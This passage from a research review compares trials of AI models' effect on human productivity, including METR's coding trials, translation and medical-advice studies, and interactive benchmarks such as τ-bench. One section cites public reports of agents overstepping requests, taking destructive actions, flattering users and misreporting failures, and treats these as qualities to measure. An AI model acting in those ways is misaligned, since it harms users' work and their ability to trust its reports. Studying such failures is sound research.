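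The objection about hourly pay is weaker. A reader quoted in *On METR's AI Coding RCT* thought hourly pay tempted developers to let the AI run and work inefficiently. They earned the same rate without AI, so pay could explain the difference only if AI gave them more chances to waste time. It may have, since the recordings show somewhat more idle time on AI tasks. Ruby, a participant who works on the code for the forum LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that distractions had often used up the time AI saved him. He would look at social media while a prompt was running and stay there long after it finished. He said he did this much less during the trial. In any case, if AI leads people to get distracted, the lost time is a real drawback of using it.

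Several other possible flaws in the trial seem minor. The slowdown was 21% among developers who completed every assigned task. METR found forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings. The slowdown was 25% when METR measured time from the recordings, compared with 24% when it used developers' own reports for the same tasks.

### Why other trials found savings

Trials in other settings found that AI saved time. In one, freelance programmers built a simple web server about 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. A trial with 96 Google developers found a 21% time saving on a more realistic task. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that this saving was no longer statistically significant after allowing for developers' skill and familiarity with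 the task.

The setting probably explains much of the disagreement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company, without assigning tools at random, and also found the smallest gains in older projects and the largest in newer ones. Developers' output rose about 12% when they adopted AI, but nearly doubled only after months of use. A trial that lasts a few weeks could miss most of that gain, though better models may also have contributed.

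### The follow-up and the missing work

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) announced that the results were unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The estimated time per task with AI was 18% lower for returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% lower for new ones (−15% to +9%).

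Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. They were probably the people who expected AI to help them most. If they were right, leaving them out makes the average time saving look too small. But the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong, so we can't assume that everyone who refused would have been much faster with AI.

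Developers who did take part could withhold tasks, and 30% to 50% said they had done so because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 without it. This also makes the measured saving too small, possibly by a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would cut the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The saving over all ten, using the kind of average that METR's equation produces, is

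$$1 - 0.95^{0.8} \times 0.10^{0.2} \approx 39\%$$

If the developer withholds the last two tasks, the trial finds a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer willing to work without AI for $150 might refuse to for $50, or might withhold the most tedious tasks. METR thinks the lower pay contributed to the problem but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Better tools therefore don't explain all of the difference in participation between the trials.

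Developers also left some submitted tasks unfinished. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on tasks that were taking too long, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was, and the time saved by AI would again look too small. Adjusting for forecast times helps if developers knew in advance which tasks would be long, but not if the difficulty surprised them.

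Time records were the other major problem, and they could bias the results in either direction. A developer might spend five minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 40 minutes, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. Recording all 55 minutes would make AI look too slow, because the developer also got other work done. Recording 15 minutes would be fairer, but it would leave out the time lost switching between tasks. A developer who forgot to record some of the checking would also make AI look too fast.

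Developers also said that the quality of their code and the number of tests they wrote sometimes differed between tasks with and without AI. The value of any time saved depends on the quality of the result.

A reanalysis of the published data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to METR's view that the missing tasks mattered. It estimated an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem able to predict to some extent where AI helps, even though they overestimate how much. If they withheld the tasks where they expected the largest savings, including those tasks would probably have raised the average.

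The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped the missing half about as much as it helped those near the top of the observed range. This gave an overall saving of about 20%. That figure is only a scenario, because nobody timed the missing work. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large savings, including the one-hour cutoff, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

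METR considered several ways to reduce these problems. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would give people less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would prevent them from choosing which tasks to submit, but it might be unlike their own work.

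### Measuring something besides time

Time is only one measure of productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures in research on AI coding assistants, but a typical study used only about five. Two studies can therefore both conclude that AI helps productivity while measuring different things.

Code that takes less time to write may take longer to change later. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 submissions added a feature to a small recipe-search web application. Participants used AI only if they liked working with it. In the second phase, 75 new participants were randomly assigned first-phase solutions written with or without AI, and each extended one without using AI.

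| Result of the second phase | Starting code written with AI | Starting code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

The difference in time looks large but could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The difference in code quality was small and also not statistically significant. The trial found no sign that AI had made the code harder to maintain, but it could have missed a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 participants in the second phase to detect one reliably.

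Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If the messiest code had made people give up, the trial would have missed some of the harm. The evidence doesn't suggest this happened, since the 24 solutions that nobody extended had nearly the same average quality score as the others. A more important limitation is that each person made one change to a small application, whereas a company may keep changing the same code for years. The trial also used tools from before coding agents were widely used.

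The first phase can't show how much time AI saved, because AI use wasn't randomly assigned. The median time was 31% shorter for AI users, but the groups also differed in other ways, including their experience with the programming language, which may explain some of the gap.

AI can also affect what people learn, which measures of speed and code quality don't capture. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But the review also describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on tests taken after people stopped using it, and most of the gain lasted a week.

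How people used AI might explain these different results. In both trials, people who used it to understand the material tended to do better than those who had it do the work. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. A company that measured only how quickly people finished would have missed both the loss and the gain.

### Why two trials can't rank two model versions

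METR's two trials seem to show AI getting better. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first trial, but returning developers took 18% less time with AI in the second. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. The two results differ by about 2.3 standard errors, based on a rough calculation from their confidence intervals that treats the trials as independent.

Better models probably explain part of the change. Ruby wrote in July 2025 that models had become far more capable since he took part that February, and that he found it much harder to believe AI was still slowing him down. But many developers had also moved from code editors to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the harness changed too. They had more practice with AI, METR paid them less, and they changed how they chose which tasks to submit. The ten returning developers may also have done better or worse in the first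 trial than the other six, so comparing their later result with the average for all 16 is misleading.

These trials measure the time tasks take with AI relative to the time they take without it, so a change in either time can change the result, even with the same people and tasks. Suppose a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it in 2025. If a better model cut the time with AI to 82 minutes, the result would change from +19% to −18%. But the result would also be −18% if the developer still took 119 minutes with the new model and, now out of practice, needed 145 minutes without AI.

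The 2025 trial measured, in only one period, how much developers overestimated AI's help, so it can't show whether that error stays the same from one version to the next. If it did, developers' answers could still show which of two versions sped up their work more. But a version that writes more confidently or starts answering sooner might increase the error.

To find out whether a new version is more useful, researchers need to give some people the old version and others the new one during the same period, with the same harness and comparable tasks. Nobody has to work without AI in such a trial, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing to take part. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 used this design.

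## Trials that give people different models

When chance decides whether a person works with the older or the newer model, the difference between the two groups is a direct estimate of what the upgrade changed. The alternative is to run one trial of the old model against no AI and another of the new model against no AI, then subtract one result from the other. That is less precise. If each group has $n$ people and the logarithm of their task times has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

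$$\text{one direct trial: } \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{two trials against no AI: } \sigma\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}}$$

because the second method adds up the random errors of four groups instead of two. To match the direct trial, each of the four groups would need twice as many people, or four times as many people overall. People's ability to work without AI would also have to stay the same from one trial to the next.

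A direct trial also avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, which METR (2026) expected to get worse as models improved. A milder problem may remain, since someone used to the newest model might not want to spend a day with an old one.

### METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6

METR published the results of its pilot on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to adapt it, is a common job in AI research. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8x.

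This figure compares the time needed to reach the same result, so it doesn't show how much better the Fable 5 group's scripts were at the end. Suppose the people with Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 (invented figures). The people with Fable 5 matched that after 4.4 hours, and might have spent the rest of the day cutting it to 18 minutes, or to 8. The speed-up would be 1.8x either way. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who stops as soon as the script is fast enough, but it would matter a lot to someone who will run it thousands of times.

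The eight hours were also active human time, which can differ from elapsed time. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) reported that Fable 5 would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. A researcher with other work to do may not mind the wait, but one who needs the result before continuing will.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether a newer model helps people more, but it comes from a pilot with one task. Software can measure a script's running time after every change, so the person and the model get quick feedback on whether an idea worked. Much professional work lacks feedback that clear. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 after Opus 4.6, so someone moving to Fable 5 from one of those would probably have gained less.

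Even so, the speed-up is large for two models only one point apart in Arena's text ratings, which suggests that chat votes did not capture a real difference between them. The speed-up is also compatible with the nearly unchanged merge rate among developers with access to Fable 5, since they may have finished sooner.

### Stronger models and faster work

Earlier trials used much weaker models but compared more of them. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers chose models with clearly different scores on existing benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

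People generally worked faster with higher-scoring models. Those without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. People with the weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, took about 10 seconds longer, while those with CodeLlama-34b saved 64 seconds and those with GPT-3.5 saved 78. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and people didn't complete significantly more tasks with any of the models.

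The time savings weren't proportional to the scores. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it (95% confidence interval: 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it (−11.2% to 24.6%). GPT-4o didn't significantly improve speed further, although the researchers added it later and so didn't randomise people between it and the other models.

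Mozannar and colleagues suggest that, beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it, because the second confidence interval is wide enough to include a gain as large as the first gain. The tasks were also short. When a person spends six minutes on a problem, some of that time goes to reading it and testing the answer, and a better model can't shorten those steps much.

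The type of task seemed to matter too. Across all the models, people with AI took 26.3% less time on data manipulation and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but they illustrate how a model can do well on a benchmark's problems without helping people with the same kind of problem.

Two trials by the economist Ali Merali treated training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a rough stand-in for capability. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, with one of 13 models or without AI. After a practice task with their assigned model, they translated texts that took about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded the results, and good grades earned a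 bonus.

For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators in this trial finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%.

Translators differed greatly around this average. Those who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved 4.9%. For example, if a text took a slow translator 12 minutes and a fast one 8, the slow translator would save about two and a half minutes and the fast one about 24 seconds. If the fast translator says the upgrade made no difference, she may be describing her own work accurately.

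The later trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), again tested 13 models, this time with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising reports, analysing experiments and preparing slides. Participants took about 8% less time per task for each year later their model was released. The reduction was 10.7% for analysis and writing, but only 4.8% for tasks that required several steps in other software, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Participants had only a chat window and very limited tools, so the trial provides little evidence of how much agents would help with those multi-step tasks.

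The 8% may also overstate the difference between older and newer models. Merali assigned people without AI a model release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the calculation treats them as users of the oldest model, part of the apparent trend comes from the benefit of having any AI.

### When opinions don't follow results

Mozannar and colleagues also asked people to rate their model's helpfulness from 1 to 10. CodeLlama-34b averaged 3.3, while the smaller CodeLlama-7b averaged 4.19. Users accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's code suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, though that gap could be due to chance. Users seem to have found the larger model less useful, even though it had a higher benchmark score and people worked faster with it.

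The participants' comments suggest why. Among people who got code suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, 54% of comments mentioned that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b. In the chat window, CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the other two models. The two CodeLlama models are different sizes from one family, not successive versions, but a new version could easily have the same faults. A company that relied on a survey would then reject an upgrade that was saving its staff time.

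In the logs, the survival of accepted suggestions matched speed better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5 were more likely to remain unchanged over the next minute than those from CodeLlama-7b. Ziegler and colleagues had found that acceptance, not survival, predicted how productive Copilot users felt. The two results are compatible if acceptance mostly reflects people's opinions and survival better reflects the quality of the code.

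Opinions can also lag behind results when the harness changes. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code and answered questions, with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. Twenty students, all regular Copilot users, spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on two tasks of the same type. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When using Copilot, the students could choose that model or one of several others, so the trial mostly tested a change of tool.

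| Measure | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time on correctly solved tasks | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time on those tasks, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Participants said that OpenHands let them do things they couldn't have done before and took less mental effort. But they weren't clearly more satisfied with it, and many would rather have kept using Copilot. A slight majority found Copilot's output easier to understand. Some complained that the agent did too much, including one who hadn't expected it to create ten files with more than 1,000 lines each.

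The difference in correct solutions is statistically significant, but the comparison of times is weaker, because it covers only about five solutions with Copilot and twelve with OpenHands. Habit may explain some of the preference for Copilot, since nobody in the trial had used a coding agent before. The complaints about control and understanding are harder to dismiss, because a programmer who has to maintain the code has good reason to prefer a tool whose changes she can follow, even if it solves fewer problems in 40 minutes.

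### Good answers that people don't use

In Merali's trial of office workers, stronger models helped people work faster but didn't improve the quality of their work. On the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether they had a weak model or a strong one.

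People improved on the answers of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, but those using the strongest models submitted worse work than the model could have produced alone. Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. This is a little puzzling, because participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so those with the best models could usually have doubled their pay by submitting the model's own answer. They may not have recognised how good it was, or they may have given the model only part of the task.

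A medical trial offers evidence for both explanations. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them descriptions of patients with common health problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned either to have access to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which, or to use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted.

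When the models received the full descriptions, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model chose the right action about as often as the people who used one, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

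Much of the loss happened during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, well below their results when tested without users, probably because users had left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users' final lists were hardly more accurate. Inconsistent answers made this harder. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

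GPT-4o's advantage over Llama 3 didn't clearly carry over to its users either. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, but neither model's users did significantly better than people without an assigned model. The models came from different companies, not two versions from one, but the disappearance of a 16-point lead when people used them is still a concern for anyone considering an upgrade.

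### Whether cheaper tests predicted the medical results

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have revealed the problem. First, they gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. On some conditions they scored above 80%, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly. Across models and scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models.

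Second, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, talked to each model and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They were also much more uniform, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

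The simulation was only slightly better than the exam at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients were 10 percentage points better at choosing an action, real people were only about two to three points better. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's. A newer simulated patient that forgot details and misunderstood advice might predict people's difficulties better, but someone would have to compare it with real people before relying on it.

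People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully than participants in the trial, who were paid £2.25 to read about a made-up patient. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results would grow.

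### Which gains reached people

Three of the trials measured both how models did alone and how people did with them.

| Stronger model or more compute | Models alone | People using them |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b, chat (Mozannar and colleagues) | 19% higher on HumanEval | 22.8% faster |
| CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5, chat (Mozannar and colleagues) | 85% higher on HumanEval | 8.3% faster, possibly by chance |
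| Ten times the training compute, office work (Merali) | 0.51 points higher grade | about 6% faster, possibly by chance; no higher grade |
| Llama 3 to GPT-4o, medical advice (Bean and colleagues) | 16 points more accurate on what to do | no clear benefit from either model |

People didn't clearly do worse with the stronger model in any row, but the size of its advantage alone was a poor guide to how much they gained. Better models helped most on tasks where people could easily give the model much of what it needed and could judge the result. A translator can paste in the whole text and is qualified to assess the translation. In METR's pilot, the script contained much of what the model needed, and anyone could time it. A member of the public with a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and then choose among suggestions that she can't check. The trials differ in too many other ways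 to prove that this is the reason, but it would explain why Merali's translators produced better work with better models while his office workers didn't.

It would also help to explain the success of OpenHands, which could read the project's files without waiting for the user to describe them. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing agents failed to solve alone, yet people working with the agent solved 60% of them. A benchmark that tests the model alone therefore doesn't measure how much a person can help a model that would otherwise fail, or hinder one that would have succeeded.

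### How large a trial has to be

Improvements between neighbouring versions may be too small for an affordable trial to detect. In Mozannar and colleagues' data, task times averaged 358 seconds with a standard deviation of 153, or 43% of the average. If times in another trial vary about as much, the number of people per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of $\delta$, at the usual 5% significance threshold, is roughly

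$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.43^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.9}{\delta^2}$$

| True time saving | People needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 45%, as in METR's pilot | about 15 |
| 23%, as between the two CodeLlama chat models | about 55 |
| 8%, Merali's estimate for a year of progress | about 450 |
| 2%, three months at the same rate | about 7,000 |

A small trial can therefore confirm a large gain but can't rule out a modest gain or loss. A trial needs fewer participants if each person uses both versions, as Chen and colleagues arranged with their two tools. But participants can't do the same task twice, so the researchers need pairs of equally hard tasks.

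Cost is a smaller obstacle for AI companies than for anyone else. The LessWrong forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposed having engineers attempt a fixed set of 50 tasks with each new model. If the tasks took an hour on average, this would cost about $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much in a field that requires scarce experts. By the formula above, 50 sessions per model would reliably detect only differences of about 24% or more. Using the same tasks for every model should make smaller differences detectable, because it reduces the effect of variation in task length.

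Another obstacle is that new models can come out before a trial is published. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had released Fable 5.2 by the time METR published its pilot in November. A developer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 can't tell from the pilot which would save her more time.

For current models, METR's pilot provides one version pair on which people's results improved along with the model's abilities. This is very weak evidence about $D$, the share of version pairs on which benchmarks and usefulness disagree. If $k$ randomly chosen pairs all agree, values of $D$ up to about $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$ remain plausible at the 95% level. That limit is 95% for one pair and still about 25% for ten.

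The pair wasn't a random choice either. Mollick called Fable 5 a very real leap over every model he had used, and researchers want to test models that seem very different. Small updates get less attention, although their higher scores are the most likely to come without any benefit to users. The older trials can't isolate the effect of a small update, because Merali's two estimate a trend across 13 models, Chen and colleagues mainly changed the tool, and Bean and colleagues compared different companies' models. Repeating the medical trial with an old and a new version of the same company's model would show whether the newer one is better at getting the facts from a patient or only at the exam.

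## Testing collaborative dispositions directly

Researchers don't need to run another full trial to test whether a model gets the facts from a patient. The same is true of most habits that users praise or complain about, such as admitting that a step failed or leaving unrelated files alone. They can set tasks that call for the behaviour, count how often it occurs and repeat the test on every new version of the model. The results are useful only if the test counts the right thing and any simulated user behaves enough like a person.

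### From complaints to counts

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which give some idea of what habits bother people. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 9.1% as sycophancy (a report can have several labels). Nobody verified the reports, and many come from sites for programmers, so the percentages reflect what people post about rather than how often agents misbehave.

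The table suggests a way to count each of seven qualities that users mention. Each quality has an opposite failure, which a test also needs to count.

| Quality | What to count | Failure at the opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Asking when a request is unclear | Tasks with a missing detail on which the model asks for that detail before acting | Asking about things that the user has already said or doesn't care about |
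| Staying within the request | Sessions in which the model changes nothing it had no permission to change | Fixing one line and not mentioning the same bug in the next |
| Keeping to standing instructions | Occasions late in a session on which the model still follows an instruction from the start | Applying an instruction where it obviously doesn't fit |
| Persisting to the end | Solvable tasks that the model finishes without a reminder to continue | Working for hours on something impossible |
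| Reporting failures truthfully | Planted failures that the model mentions in its final report | Listing so many trivial problems that the reader misses the serious one |
| Explaining intelligibly | Readers who can say what changed and what remains to be done after reading only the summary | Simplifying until the summary is wrong |
| Disagreeing when the user is wrong | Planted errors that the model corrects, and keeps correcting when the user insists | Disputing correct statements or reasonable choices |

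A count from one kind of task can be misleading. A model that asks a question before every task will never miss an unclear request, but it will soon annoy its users. Testers therefore need some tasks that call for a question and some that don't. A simple score for asking is

$$J = P(\text{asks} \mid \text{unclear}) - P(\text{asks} \mid \text{clear})$$

A model's score for asking clarifying questions is the percentage of unclear tasks on which it asks, minus the percentage of clear tasks on which it asks. Suppose an old version asks on 40% of unclear tasks and 5% of clear ones, while the new version asks on 80% and 60% (invented figures). The new version asks more often, but its score falls from 35 points to 20 because it has become worse at telling when a question is needed. The same subtraction works for disagreement (with wrong users minus correct ones) and persistence (on solvable tasks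 minus impossible ones).

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed details from software problems and found that models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. When models asked a simulated user for the missing information, they solved many more of the problems.

### A test conversation, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an influential interactive test in which a simulated user brings 115 tasks to a shop's customer service agent and 50 to an airline's. The agent can read a policy document and use tools that look up or change records in a database. The simulated user has private instructions that the agent can learn about only through conversation.

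In one task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

She might begin by asking for both the return and the exchange. The agent looks up the order and finds that the shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. A hasty agent might make the exchange at once, but a better one explains the rule and asks which she would prefer. She doesn't mention that she wants the larger saving until the agent asks. The agent works out that returning the bottle saves \$54.04 and the exchange \$41.64, tells her both figures, gets her confirmation and arranges the return.

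A program then passes the agent only if the final database matches the only correct outcome and both amounts appear in the agent's messages. This makes grading fast and consistent while letting the wording of the conversation vary freely. But an agent that broke the shop's rules by arranging the return without asking for confirmation could also pass.

This score also leaves out how much effort the customer had to make. A tester could record the number of messages she sends and estimate her average cost in minutes as

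$$(1-p)F + mc$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, $F$ is the time it takes her to sort out a failure, $m$ is the number of messages she sends and $c$ is the time each one takes. The following figures are invented, with $F$ at 20 minutes and $c$ at half a minute.

| Agent | Success rate | Customer's messages | Average cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses what she wants | 40% | 2 | 13 minutes |
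| Asks about the choice | 90% | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Confirms every detail | 90% | 11 | 7.5 minutes |

A benchmark that scored only success would rank the last two agents equally. If failures took only a minute to fix, the guessing agent would take the least of her time, so how much an agent should ask depends on the work.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency, because a company handling thousands of similar requests needs an agent that succeeds every time. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed in all of $k$ runs is

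$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks (here $c$ counts successful runs). An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has a 62% chance of succeeding twice in a row, but a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but only about 25% eight times out of eight. A new version could keep the same average and become much more useful by failing less unpredictably.

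### Tests that give the user more to do

Later tests gave the user a larger role. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which added 114 telecom tasks where both the model and the user can use tools, as when a technician talks a customer through changing a phone's settings. UserBench (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had simulated users reveal their preferences gradually. On average, models' answers gave users everything they wanted only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

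Several tests from 2026 give agents longer tasks that involve files. SWE-Together recreates real developers' sessions with a simulated user who adapts to what the new agent does, and SWE-DIVE turns existing coding benchmarks into conversations. In Cowork-Gym, the simulated user can see a workspace that persists throughout the job. These tests can show whether an agent keeps following an early instruction or leaves part of a job undone, which a short customer service call can't.

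*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) also let the person and the agent work at the same time and send messages whenever they liked. It tested simulated users and real people on travel plans, data analysis and summaries of related research. Real users judged the best collaborative agents' results better than those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research summaries.

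Collaboration also had drawbacks. With simulated users, collaborative agents more often failed to deliver anything within the step limit. GPT-4o's delivery rate for travel plans fell from 87% to 75%, though the plans it delivered scored higher. In data analysis, both its delivery rate and its score fell. Of the sessions with real people, 65% had communication failures and 40% had failures of situational awareness, such as losing track of what was happening in the shared work. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

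To measure who took the initiative, Shao, Samuel and colleagues had a language model mark each message that directed the work or established a shared understanding. If the agent sent a share $p$ of these messages and the person sent the rest, the balance of initiative is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes all the initiative. An agent that sent one in ten of them would score 0.47, but so would an agent that left only one in ten to the person. The measure therefore can't distinguish a passive agent from a domineering one, and an even split isn't always best. Someone who wants a routine table updated may prefer to give one instruction and leave.

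CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used simulated conversations to train a model, rewarding each reply according to how the rest of the conversation was likely to go. A question could therefore be rewarded if it led to a better result several turns later. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Training with simulated users can thus give a model habits that real people like, at least in that study's writing tasks.

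### Separating the person's ability from the model's

People differ in how well they work with AI, which can distort a comparison if one version happens to get the more skilled users. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, addressed this by having 93 freelance workers, matched to tasks from their own occupations, complete 386 sessions with randomly assigned agents. They modelled the grade $y$ for each session as

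$$y = s_A + s_H + \varepsilon$$

where $s_A$ is the agent's skill, $s_H$ is the person's skill at working with agents and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If someone does well with every agent, the calculation attributes this to the person. If her work improves whenever she has a particular agent, it attributes the improvement to the agent.

| Agent | Score when working with people | Score when working alone |
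|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The agents' ranking when working with people was the reverse of their ranking when working alone. Only the rankings are comparable, because the first column is a cautious estimate of the agent's skill and the second is an average grade. The differences could come from the models or the harnesses, because each model ran in its own company's harness. The harness can matter, since Claude Cowork, which used the same model as Claude Code but had a graphical interface, scored 76.7.

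The ranking is less certain than it looks. Shao, Wang and colleagues calculated a probability above 99.9% that Claude Cowork was better than Claude Code, but when they repeatedly resampled their sessions, Claude Cowork came first only 71% of the time. The graders were also AI agents, including Claude Code. Favouritism probably doesn't explain why Claude Code ranked first among the three, because it came last when the agents worked alone.

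The most skilled quarter of workers beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter did so in 27%. This gap is partly circular, because Shao, Wang and colleagues estimated the workers' skill from grades of the same sessions. Still, it illustrates why a company shouldn't test a new version only on its most enthusiastic users.

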